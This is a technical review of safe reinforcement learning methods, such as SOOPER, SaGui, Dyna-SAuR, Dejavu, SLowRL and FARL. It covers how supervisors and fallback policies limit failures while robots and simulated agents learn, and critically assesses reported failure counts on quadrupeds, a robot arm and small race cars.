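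The first test was a hovership, a craft that moves only up and down and must not hit the ground. Gravity grows stronger near the ground, and the thruster has limited power. The craft had to descend from a height of 1.8 to 1.3 as fast as possible. The second was an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart. The cart had to reach a point 1.5 units along its track without tilting the pole more than 45 degrees or reaching the end of the track. Tseng compared the supervised agent with one that learned from scratch using the same automatic penalty.

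| Test | Runs | Failure rate with supervisor | Failure rate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovership | 50 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10 | 0.0312 | 0.6996 |

Tseng reports a 33-fold reduction on the pendulum, but the two rates give a reduction of about 22-fold. The supervised pendulum agent's rate also varied widely, averaging 0.031 with a spread of 0.055. Both supervised agents learned faster than those trained from scratch, and the pendulum agent also performed better at the end.

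The hovership's zero failures are less impressive because the agent that learned from scratch also rarely failed. In a separate test, the supervisor found no allowed action 0.28% of the time, more than three times the failure rate of the agent from scratch, although the two figures come from different conditions. If a third of those cases had ended in a crash instead of a reset, the advantage over that agent could have disappeared.

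The pendulum result is large enough to hold despite this objection, since the supervisor failed to find an allowed action in only 2.2% of its test. But the experiment can't separate the supervisor's effect from that of the starting policy and critic, because the agent trained from scratch had none of the three. SQRL was compared with an unsupervised agent that at least had the same pre-training.

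### A guide that explores without a goal

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) presents SaGui, short for Safe Guide, which gives the first-stage policy a larger role. This policy, called the guide, learns to move around safely without any goal. It then helps a second policy, the student, learn the actual task. The guide earns a reward for the distance it covers at each step, because a policy that acted at random stayed in a small area.

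The guide and the student may observe different things. A guide for the car would need the car's speed and its distance from the curb, while the student would also need the location of the parking space. Yang, Simão and colleagues prove that a safe guide stays safe in the new task under three conditions:

- The available actions are the same.
- The limit on expected cost was at least as strict in the first stage.
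- The details hidden from the guide make no difference to the expected cost of any action under any policy.

The last condition fails if, for example, the parking space lies on a patch of ice that the guide can't observe.

SaGui lets the student act without checking each action. In its better version, the guide takes over after the first unsafe event and controls the rest of the episode. This can suit a problem that allows a few unsafe events per episode, as SaGui's definition of safety does, but it would not suit the running robot.

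The student also receives a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to choose:

r(s, a) + β · log π_guide(a | s)

The weight β rises when the student exceeds the cost limit and falls when it is safe, so the guide's influence fades as the student improves. Because the guide generates some of the data, the algorithm reweights each record by how likely the student was to choose the same action.

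The tests used three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated environments for safe learning. A robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting fragile objects. Nothing changed between episodes in the simplest task, while all the objects moved to random places in the hardest. SaGui stayed within the safety limit throughout training in all three tasks. The only other method to do so relied on an expert that had already learned the target task, and its student was not safe without that expert. Two standard algorithms designed to keep within such limits exceeded the limit early in training in the two easier tasks and never became safe in the hardest.

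The same two algorithms were no safer when they started from a pre-trained policy, and were sometimes less safe. Yang, Simão and colleagues suspect that a policy trained on one reward adapts poorly to another. This is evidence against relying on a safe starting policy alone, since further learning can make it unsafe. Ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, support the same conclusion. When the student collected all the data, it eventually became safe but broke the limit early in training. When the guide collected all the data, training stayed safe, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy. Gradually handing control from the guide to the student did not keep training safe in the two harder tasks.

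*Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, makes the weaker claim that the method "almost completely" prevents violations in the new task.

### Failures before the count begins

All these failure rates cover only the second stage. Srinivasan and colleagues plot their agents' failure rates during pre-training but give no totals. The plots suggest that SQRL failed less often there too. Tseng does not count first-stage failures, and Yang, Simão and colleagues state that they leave the guide's training out of the evaluation. The 649 violations recorded beforehand on Recovery RL's surgical robot show that the number of omitted failures can be large.

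Whether the omission matters depends on the alternative. Let F₁ be the number of failures in the first stage, F₂ the number during each new task with the supervisor, and F₀ the number during each new task without any of this preparation. If a first-stage failure does w times as much damage as one in the new task, preparation pays off after n tasks if

n · (F₀ − F₂) > w · F₁

The quadruped's second stage lasted 500,000 steps, or about 1,000 episodes if none ended early. If the failure percentages refer to episodes, the supervisor reduced falls from roughly 150 to 50. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that skipped the first stage would also fall 150 times, and that the first stage causes 400 falls. If all falls were equally harmful, the supervisor would have to be used on more than four new tasks before it prevented more falls than the first stage caused. If a fall in the first stage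 did only a hundredth as much damage as a later one, one new task would be enough for the supervisor to reduce the total damage.

For a simulator, w is close to zero, so the count hardly matters as long as the supervisor remains valid outside it. The count matters much more if the first stage runs on the physical machine. Tseng considers this case, where developers can tolerate one round of failures but must then teach the machine several tasks. Yang, Simão and colleagues likewise argue that the effort of training a guide becomes negligible when many students use it. However, their experiments measure only one new task in each environment.

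## How can an agent improve on a safe starting policy without becoming unsafe?

A safe starting policy shows one way to act without failing, but the best policy may pass through states that the starting policy never visits. Suppose a designer trains a car's starting policy in a simulator and, not knowing how well the real road grips, assumes a deceleration of only 2 m/s². At 80 km/h, the policy starts braking 123 metres from the curb. On a dry road, the car could wait until it is 31 metres away. The starting policy's runs contain no fast driving that close to the curb, and trying it blindly could wreck the car.

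The car can learn how slippery the road is by braking as hard as it can further back. At 200 metres from the curb, it will stop in time even on the slickest road the designer considered. Suppose such tests show that the car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more. It then needs at most 41 metres to stop from full speed, so it can keep that speed until it is 41 metres from the curb. The car has enlarged its safe region using only data collected inside the old one.

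This works only if the agent looks for informative actions. Gentle braking would not have revealed the limit of the car's grip, and hard braking 200 metres from the curb earns no reward, so an agent that pursued only reward would have no reason to try it. The road near the curb must also resemble the road further back, because a patch of ice 50 metres from the curb would make the conclusion wrong.

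Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, gave an early proof that an agent can enlarge its safe region in this way. They modeled the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose error bars widen away from the data. If the system behaves regularly enough, the agent can collect data safely and use them to improve its control and expand the region. In a simulation, the agent learned to control an inverted pendulum without ever letting it fall. However, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method needed a manual reset at every time step and a grid over the state space, neither of which their own algorithm, SOOPER, requires.

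### A cautious policy from a simulator

SOOPER needs a starting policy that is already safe on the real system. One way to get it is *domain randomization*, which trains a policy in many variants of a simulator, with different friction, masses or motor strengths. A policy that does well across the variants on average can still fail on the real machine. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, therefore raise the cost of an action when the variants disagree about its result:

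training cost = c(s, a) + λ · disagreement(s, a)

Here c is the ordinary cost, such as 1 for a collision, and λ sets how cautious the policy becomes.

Suppose three variants of the road allow decelerations of 2, 5 and 8 m/s². If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes as hard as it can for a tenth of a second, the variants predict speeds of 9.8, 9.5 and 9.2 m/s. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², all three predict 9.8 m/s and the penalty disappears. The penalty therefore favours early, gentle braking, which works on all three roads. In their tests, As and colleagues found that spikes in disagreement coincided with unstable behaviour, such as stumbling or flipping over.

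On two physical robots, policies trained this way met their safety constraints without any real-world training, and SPiDR did substantially better than the other methods in safety and performance. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that the guarantee depends on the range of variants the designer assumed. If the real road allows only 1 m/s², three variants that all allow at least 2 m/s² may agree on a wrong prediction.

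Caution also reduces reward. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that worst-case methods produce overly conservative policies, and proposes adjusting how much risk the policy takes while it runs on the real system. SOOPER keeps the cautious policy as a safety fallback while training a better one.

### SOOPER's rule for handing over

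SOOPER stands for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL. As in other constrained Markov decision processes, the designer sets a limit d, here called the budget, on the expected discounted cost of an episode. With a budget of zero, the starting policy would choose every action, because the rule below requires a total strictly under the budget.

The algorithm learns a model of the system from recorded steps, using an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state. The average of their predictions is the model's output, and their standard deviation σ(s, a) measures its uncertainty. The predictions tend to differ more where the networks have less data.

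Before each action, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the starting policy for good:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵏ · ( c(sₖ, aₖ) + λ · ‖σ(sₖ, aₖ)‖ ) ]

The sum runs over the future steps k = 0, 1, 2, …, with next states from the average prediction. The second term makes the estimate pessimistic by counting uncertainty as harm. Finding the worst case directly would require searching all models that fit the data for the one with the highest cost, which is intractable. Wendl and colleagues prove that Q is at least as high as this worst case if λ is large enough. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead approximates the worst case by enforcing the limits on a finite sample of possible models.

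At step t, the task policy may act only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise the starting policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Recovery RL can hand control back at the next step, but SOOPER's safety proof relies on the starting policy keeping control, because Q is the cost of following that policy from then on.

### One episode with numbers

Suppose a small race car has to reach a goal behind some tyres, with d = 5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. At step 30 it brushes a tyre and incurs a cost of 2.2, or 1.6 after discounting.

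| Step | Cost so far | Q for the proposed action | Q after discounting | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Task policy |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Task policy |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | Task policy |
| 41 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 5.2 | Starting policy |

At step 41, the task policy proposes steering into a gap between two tyres that the car has never entered. The estimate is 5.4, of which, say, 1.4 is predicted cost and 4.0 is uncertainty. Because the estimate exceeds 5, the starting policy takes over and drives the long way round.

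The car has still recorded its approach to the gap, and the networks train on those steps. If later episodes reduce the uncertainty from 4.0 to 1.0, Q falls to 2.4 and the total to 3.2. The car may then enter the gap, even if it has brushed the same tyre on the way. This expands the safe region without changing the budget or the starting policy.

Discounting makes the rule more lenient late in an episode. If no step can cost more than 1, the predicted cost cannot exceed 100, and after about 300 steps a cost of 100 counts as less than 5. A car that had used none of its budget could then expect a cost at every remaining step without triggering the rule, unless the uncertainty term prevented this. The theorem covers this discounted cost, but the experiments measured the plain sum of costs, in which late collisions count as much as early ones.

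### Why imagined episodes end at the takeover

The task policy does much of its learning in episodes that the ensemble generates, where a crash does no harm. SOOPER applies the same rule in these imagined episodes and ends each one when the starting policy would take over. The last reward is a cautious estimate of the total reward the starting policy would earn from that state onwards.

In the example, suppose the starting policy would earn another 6 points by driving around the tyres. Steering into the forbidden gap is then worth 6 points to the task policy, because the starting policy takes over. If a slightly wider route stays within the rule and earns 10, the task policy learns to take it, but if the best alternative earned only 4, the task policy would do better to let the starting policy finish. SAILR also ends the record at an intervention, but its fixed reward of −1 discourages handing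 over even when the fallback policy would do well.

Wendl and colleagues tested a version without these early endings on the race car and on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. Its costs stayed high because the policy got no training signal about when the starting policy would step in. With the endings, costs fell and the starting policy took over less often over time. Another version kept the rule for handing over but trained the task policy with CRPO, a standard algorithm for cost limits. Learning remained safe but was slower, and the final reward was lower across the environments.

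The imagined rewards also include a bonus proportional to ‖σ‖. SOOPER therefore penalizes uncertainty when checking an action but rewards it when training the policy. The bonus draws the policy toward unfamiliar states, and the rule limits how far it can go into them. On the cart-and-pole task, a small bonus left the safe region too small, while a large one made the agent spend too much time exploring.

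### What the two theorems assume

The safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The designer chooses δ. The main assumptions are:

- The starting policy meets the budget under every model consistent with what the designer knew beforehand.
- The learned model is *calibrated*, meaning that the true dynamics always lie within a known multiple of σ from the average prediction.
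- The system's behaviour and the costs change smoothly from state to state, with known bounds on how fast.
- Random disturbances are Gaussian and have a fixed variance.

Calibration matters most while the agent learns. If all the networks wrongly predict good grip on a patch of ice, the estimated uncertainty σ is small there and the rule lets the car drive onto it. In the theory, calibration follows from smoothness assumptions. The experiments use neural networks, and Wendl and colleagues found their uncertainty estimates reliable in practice but have no proof that they are calibrated.

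The second theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between the return of the best policy within the budget and the return the agent actually earns, summed over all N episodes. It says that the regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much information the data can provide about the system. If Γ were constant, a hundred times as many episodes would mean ten times as much total regret, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. Γ normally grows too, and the average is certain to vanish only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N.

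The proof relies on the best policy being safe. SOOPER interrupts that policy only because the model is uncertain, so the interruptions decrease as the uncertainty shrinks. Several earlier methods first explored without regard to reward and proved guarantees only for the final policy. SOOPER's regret bound also covers the reward lost during learning.

### Five simulated tasks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics, such as the length of the pole or the strength of the motors, changed after the starting policy had been trained. In the racing task, the starting policy came from a simulator that left out how tyres interact with the ground, and learning continued in one that included it. SPiDR supplied the starting policies. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard algorithms for cost limits, all starting from the same policies,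 with five runs per method.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks. In each task, it matched or beat every other method that stayed within the limit. The researchers estimated average costs from batches of 128 episodes, so individual episodes could still have had high costs.

Three further tests changed what the agent started with or could observe:

- In a navigation task from Safety Gym, the starting policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator. SOOPER earned more than the other methods and stayed within the limit.
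- In the cart-and-pole task, the agent received three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. The ensemble predicted the compressed output of an image network that the researchers had trained beforehand. SOOPER came close to the best possible performance within the limit.
- For all five original tasks, the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1. This noise broke the theorem's Gaussian assumption, but SOOPER still met the limits.

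The physical test used a remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the controls and tracking cameras made the car's behaviour harder to predict. The starting policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then continued training on the car itself. Over five runs, the average reward rose to roughly twice that of the starting policy, while the average cost stayed within the safety limit throughout. In a second experiment, SOOPER started with a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car and also improved on it within the limit.

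The cost of touching a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a fast collision counted far more towards the limit than a light touch. The car could therefore touch some tyres and still stay within the limit. The result shows that the method can work on a fast machine with imperfect measurements, but mistakes do little harm when a small car is driving among tyres.

The starting policy also helped by guiding exploration. In one test, the goal in the navigation task had half its usual radius, which made it harder to find. Two agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, although one of them had the starting policy as its fallback. An agent that began with the starting policy and used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which used the starting policy for both.

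### Dyna-SAuR: widening the filter itself

SOOPER can't start without a safe policy. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents Dyna-SAuR, which needs only a definition of failure and some initial data from the system. It learns a supervisor by repeating four steps:

1. Train an ensemble on all the data collected so far, and mark the states and actions where its predictions are sufficiently certain.
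2. Train the supervisor entirely in the model to avoid both failure states and uncertain regions, until it passes a test there.
3. Train a task policy with the supervisor on, using both imagined and real steps.
4. Add the real steps to the data and begin again, with a new supervisor and a new task policy.

Uncertain regions limit where the agent can go. When the agent takes real steps near the edge of one, the model becomes more certain there, and the next supervisor can let the agent go further. SOOPER can enter an uncertain region if the extra penalty fits within the budget, whereas Dyna-SAuR's supervisor treats entering one as a failure.

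The supervisor divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones with a straight boundary, and replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action. For each state it outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. The vector points toward the safe actions, and a longer vector forbids more actions. For a cart pushed with a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right), u = 0.75 allows only forces of at least 0.5. With u = 0.25, every force above −0.5 is allowed, so only hard pushes to the left are forbidden.

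During training, the supervisor receives a reward of 1 for every safe and certain step and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving the safe and certain region, which ends the imagined episode. With γ = 0.99, the value of a state ranges from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for no failure. A value of 0 means failure after about 69 steps. Training also subtracts a small penalty for the length of u, because a supervisor that forbade almost everything could otherwise score just as well.

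The first test was a cart that had to drive to a goal while keeping a pole within a range of angles. The second was Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors, which had to walk fast while keeping its torso within limits. The comparison covered ten runs of each method:

| Method | Failures during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | At most one on the cart; at least 100 times fewer than the others on both tasks | Best of the safety methods on the cart; level with PPO-Lagrangian on Walker |
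| PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a fine for failures | At least 100 times more than Dyna-SAuR | Level with Dyna-SAuR on Walker |
| DH-RL, which learns a supervisor by interacting with the system | At least 100 times more | Below Dyna-SAuR on the cart |
| Infoprop-Dyna, which ignores safety | At least 100 times more | Highest on both tasks |

The failure counts leave out the initial data. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL received the same number of pre-training steps before the count began, so no method had more early experience than the others. All the tests ran in simulation.

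On the cart, the initial data lay far from the goal, so the certain region had to grow a long way before the agent could reach the goal. Reward rose gradually as the region expanded, with almost no failures. On Walker, the region grew less and reward stopped improving. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* identifies expanding the region in systems with many variables as a limitation. This is plausibly harder because a region in 17 dimensions has far more directions in which to grow than one in four, and each real run explores only a thin path through it.

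On the cart task, removing any of three parts of the method made the results worse. The supervisor never became reliable when it had to learn the boundary's direction and position as separate, unbounded numbers. Without the penalty for forbidding too much, the agent stayed safe but earned less reward. The method also starts imagined episodes more often from situations where the supervisor previously failed, and failures increased without this.

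### Testing a new policy before it acts

SOOPER and Dyna-SAuR supervise a policy while it runs. Another approach keeps the old policy in control until a new one has passed a safety test. In *SPoRt*, Cloete and colleagues train a new policy from a safe one while keeping its violations under a user-chosen bound. A looser bound can allow better task performance.

Tangri and Calliess propose a test called Dejavu for policies trained in a simulator. It estimates what a new policy would cost on the real system using only runs of the current, safe policy. Each recorded cost gets a weight, which is the product over all steps so far of

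probability of the action under the new policy / its probability under the current policy

Suppose the current policy brakes hard in 20% of cases and the new one would do so in 60%. Hard braking carries a penalty of 0.1, and gentle braking carries none. Each recorded case of hard braking gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the estimated average penalty for the new policy is 0.2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.06. This equals its true average penalty, 0.6 × 0.1, even though the new policy has never controlled the car.

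Dejavu then calculates an upper confidence bound on the cost and installs the new policy only if this bound is below the limit. The bound stays valid however often the program checks it, so the program can stop collecting data as soon as the policy passes. The theorem covers an unlimited series of updates:

P(any installed policy ever exceeds the cost limit) ≤ α₀ + α

Here α₀ is the probability that the first policy was unsafe, and α is an allowance for all later mistakes. The simplest way to divide α is to give half to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These shares never total more than α, however many tests follow. Dejavu also passes a successful test's share on to later tests, which saves data.

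The simulator's accuracy doesn't appear in Dejavu's bound. A poor simulator produces policies that fail the test or need more real data to pass, but it doesn't make a false pass more likely. SPiDR's guarantee, by contrast, depends on choosing the right range of simulators. Dejavu requires independent episodes, unchanging real dynamics, bounded costs and a known cap on the weights. Each new policy must also be chosen without using the data that will test it.

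The weights limit how far one update can go. If a policy made the choice with weight 3 at ten steps in a row, the weights would multiply to 59,049, and a few unusual runs would dominate the estimate. If the current policy never brakes late, its records contain no evidence about late braking. Dejavu therefore trains each new policy to stay close to the current one. Once installed, the new policy supplies data for the next small change.

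Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks with 20 runs each. One simulator stood in for the real system, and a second, deliberately optimistic one was used to produce new policies. With a total allowance of 10% for unsafe updates, Dejavu met its guarantee on every task. It earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe, and more than an older testing method that hardly improved on its first policy. Constrained policy optimisation, which trained directly on the first simulator, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

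SPiDR used no data from that stand-in, although the researchers had to tune its penalty for each task. Dejavu was allowed ten million steps on two of the tasks and one million on the third. At the race car's rate of 60 steps per second, ten million steps would take 46 hours of driving.

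## What happened when supervised agents learned on physical robots?

Few supervised agents have learned on physical robots, which cannot stop a fall halfway, start the next trial at once or run faster than real time as a simulator can. Recovery RL trained an agent on a surgical robot and SOOPER trained one on a race car, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a drone with policies that had finished learning in a simulator. Five more studies, published between 2022 and 2026, put supervised agents on two four-legged robots, a robot arm, a small race car and a wheeled robot.

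### What hardware adds to the problem

A supervisor on a real machine works with measurements that are noisy and slightly out of date. The car travelling at 10 metres per second, seven metres from the curb, can stop with 75 centimetres to spare. If its distance reading is a tenth of a second old, the car is already a metre closer and can no longer stop, but the supervisor would still accept gentle braking. The humanoid in *FAITH* faces delays of this size because its laser scanner delivers ten scans a second, and the policy, which sets joint positions 50 times a second, reuses the latest scan in between. In hardware tests, the robot regained its balance after a light push without touching the boxes around it. These demonstrations did not measure the effect of scanner noise or of delays in control and communication.

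The gap between simulation and reality affects the supervisor as well as the task policy. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *SLowRL* that learning the boundary of the safe region purely in simulation often failed because the result did not match how a real robot makes contact with the ground. They set the boundary by hand instead.

Falls and abrupt commands also wear out the robot, and after a fall somebody usually has to return it to the start. *Back to Base* (Begzadic et al., 2025) proposes a safety filter that also steers the system back for the next trial, so that training can continue without a person. The filter was demonstrated on a version of the cart-and-pole task.

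*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a fallback controller to reduce falls, but only on simulated robots. According to the paper, a real robot would still need emergency stops, human supervision and formal safety validation, because the hand-designed safe region may be wrong and the fallback controller can fail.

### A quadruped learns new gaits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported an early hardware result on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kilograms. The task policy chose the rhythm of the steps and, in some tasks, where the feet should land. A conventional controller then used an approximate model of the robot to compute the motor torques, so much of the skill of staying upright was in place before learning began.

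The supervisor stepped in if the robot's body was below 20 or above 30 centimetres, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. A fallback controller then steadied the robot for one second before the task policy resumed. Yang and colleagues set these limits by hand, adjusting them on the real robot while it ran a random policy until they found settings that prevented falls. They do not report how often the robot fell during these adjustments.

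The researchers had also trained a neural network as the fallback, but a controller with fewer adjustable settings, tuned in simulation, worked better on the robot. They suspect that fewer settings left less room for errors from the simulator.

| Task | Task policy at the start | Data collection | Falls | Steps under the fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | Untrained | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
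| Catwalk, with the feet close together | Untrained | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Balancing on two legs | Trained in simulation | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four hops, compared with two |

In the balancing task, the fallback still controlled two-thirds of the steps at the end, so the small number of falls was due more to the fallback than to what the agent had learned.

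Yang and colleagues left the unsupervised methods out of the real-robot experiments because these could not complete ten runs without falling, the amount of data needed for one policy update, so the study has no count of real-robot falls without the supervisor. They did try Recovery RL on the catwalk, where it also prevented every fall during the first update, but its fallback took over in 75.6% of steps. Its safety critic had trained in simulation on a policy that sought out failures, so it overestimated the risk of an ordinary policy.

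In simulation, the supervisor handed back control only if the model predicted that the task policy would stay within the limits for the next 0.16 seconds. The robot didn't have enough computing time for this prediction, so the supervisor used the fixed one-second pause instead. In the simulated catwalk, dropping the prediction raised falls during training from 335 to 551.

### SLowRL: changing only a few weights

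Yang and colleagues' robot learned two of its gaits from scratch. Daneshmand and colleagues instead start with a policy that can already trot or jump in a simulator, then correct it on a Unitree Go2, a newer quadruped. Their method, SLowRL, combines a supervisor with a limit on how much the policy can change.

Each layer of the policy network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. *Low-rank adaptation*, a technique from language models, keeps W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

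output = W₀x + BAx

In SLowRL, A is a single row and B a single column, so A reduces the input to one number and B multiplies that number by a separate weight for each output. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs then has 512 weights to train instead of 65,536. Across the whole system, the number of trainable weights falls by about 99%. B starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the behaviour it learned in simulation.

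The supervisor monitors the robot's state and switches to a fallback policy when it predicts, for example, that the robot will tilt too far. The fallback policy only returns the robot to a stable stance. It was trained in a simulator with varied masses, friction and pushes, and the same policy is used for both trotting and jumping.

Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls, collisions and movements beyond the joints' limits during fine-tuning. The table gives averages over four runs.

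| Fine-tuning | Failures, trot | Failures, jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no supervisor | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with supervisor | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Few weights, with supervisor | 0 | 2.0 |

The supervisor alone removed about half of the failures in trotting and three-quarters in jumping. Restricting the weights accounts for the rest, but nobody tested this without the supervisor, so it is unclear how well the restriction alone would protect the robot. The starting policy was also deliberately fragile.

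These counts need some caution because Daneshmand and colleagues do not say whether the failures were counted on the robot or in a second simulator, and their text and table give different numbers. For the supervised jump with all weights, the text gives 27 failures and the table gives 17.5. The text also gives zero failures for SLowRL on both tasks, which the table does not.

The only physical-robot results reported are for the jump. After 60 minutes, SLowRL had raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while fine-tuning all weights with the same supervisor levelled off near −15. The pattern of foot contacts also became 9% more consistent. The robot jumped on flat ground, and motion-capture cameras supplied its position and velocity, which a robot outside the laboratory would have to estimate.

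The paper's headline figure, a 46.5% saving in fine-tuning time, comes from simulation, not the physical robot. It is the average of 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping when a policy from one simulator was adapted to another, which ran in real time to imitate hardware.

The restriction also made the movements smoother. In trotting, the change from one motor command to the next shrank by 88.9% during training, compared with 38.9% when all weights were free. In jumping, the reductions were 35.7% and 5.7%. Smoother commands should reduce wear, although the study did not measure it.

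In another test between simulators, fine-tuning did not converge when the value function was left unchanged, because its estimates still reflected the first simulator's physics. A safety critic trained in a simulator may also need updating when the physics changes.

### FARL: failures that need a person

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intervention-requiring failures* for mistakes that interrupt training or destroy something. Examples include breaking a glass, spilling water, damaging the robot arm, and pushing an object off the table so that somebody has to fetch it. The term excludes mistakes that only lose a little time, such as missing a target, after which the arm can usually try again.

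Their method, FARL, begins with three kinds of demonstrations. Some show how to do the task, some show how to get out of a dangerous situation, and some end in failure. The first two kinds train the task policy and the fallback policy. Recordings of the task and of failures train a world model, which predicts what will happen over the next few steps. Before each action, the supervisor lets the task policy run ahead inside this model and computes

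predicted risk = C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … + γᴴC_H

where C_k is the failure signal predicted k steps ahead, γ a discount factor and H the number of steps. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the fallback policy acts. The world model and the fallback then stay fixed while the task policy learns on the robot. Li and colleagues chose not to keep training the fallback because they had too few records of failure.

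They built a benchmark, FailureBench, from four simulated tasks. The table shows how many episodes contained a failure during one million training steps, for FARL and for a version of it that replaced the world model with a safety critic like Recovery RL's.

| Task | What counts as a failure | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck | The puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 |
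| Kick a ball into a goal | The ball crosses the boundary | 879 | 1,687 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | The object hits the wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Push an object past a vase | Something hits the vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

Looking ahead helped most with the rolling ball. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a supervisor, FARL reduced failure episodes by 43.6% on average. It still failed hundreds or thousands of times in each task, far more than anyone would accept on a real arm. Three standard algorithms for cost limits, starting from the same policy, earned much less reward. In the puck task, the best of them scored 421 points, compared with 4,594 for FARL.

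The physical tests used a Franka Emika Panda arm that received about five commands a second, and a camera located the objects. The arm pushed an object that the researchers treated as fragile, pushed another past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicked a ball across uneven turf. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task recording demonstrations by remote control, and they deliberately steered the arm into failures to record those too. Training then lasted 50 episodes per task. Li and colleagues explain on the project's website that the supervised and unsupervised arms started from the same policy and explored with the same amount of randomness.

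With the supervisor, failures fell by 73.1%. This percentage is based on individual steps in a failure, while the benchmark's is based on episodes, so the two are not directly comparable. It excludes the deliberate failures in the demonstrations.

The effect on performance is harder to establish. The table gives average returns before and after training on the real arm.

| Task | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
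|---|---|---|
| Fragile object | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Ball on turf | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

Li and colleagues report that FARL raised performance by 11.3%, which is its average gain over its own starting score. By the same calculation, the unsupervised agent gained 15.0%. The supervised agent finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but by less than the standard deviations of about 80 to 100 points. Both agents began with the same policy, so the gaps between their starting scores also show how noisy the measurements were. The supervisor clearly prevented failures, but these data show neither a gain nor a loss in final skill.

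### A race car with no simulator training

The other approach to the simulation gap is to skip training in a simulator. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023) put a randomly initialised policy on an F1Tenth car, which is a tenth the size of a Formula One car. The policy learned to steer around a track at a constant 2 metres per second, using distances from a laser scanner.

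The supervisor had much more information than the policy. It had a map of the track and a model of how the car turns, from which Evans and colleagues computed the safe set in advance. They divided the track into squares 2.5 centimetres wide, with 41 possible headings in each. Starting with all the states on the track, K₀, they repeatedly removed every state from which no steering angle led to a remaining one:

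Kᵢ₊₁ = the states in Kᵢ from which some steering angle leads back into Kᵢ

States in which the car is close to a wall and pointing at it drop out early. The removal spreads inward from the walls until no more states drop out, and the remaining states form the safe set. Ten times a second, the supervisor predicted the state that the proposed steering would lead to. If that state lay outside the safe set, a simple controller steered toward the centre line instead. The supervisor did not check the controller's steering, but relied on the middle of the track being safe.

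The only reward was a penalty of −1 for each intervention. Each intervention also ended the training episode, as in SAILR. The agent needed no reward for progress because the car moved forward at a fixed speed.

At first the supervisor corrected nearly every action and the car weaved from side to side. After 300 to 400 steps, the supervisor intervened much less. Training took two laps, or about 800 steps, and the car never crashed. The driving took only 80 seconds, but the whole process lasted about ten minutes because the car stopped after every 20 steps to update its policy.

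Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the agent with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. On the training track, the agent trained on the real car finished a lap in 32.5 seconds and the one trained in the simulator took 35.5 seconds. On a smaller track that neither had seen, they took 10.1 and 12.8 seconds, respectively. The simulator-trained agent swerved more and so drove farther.

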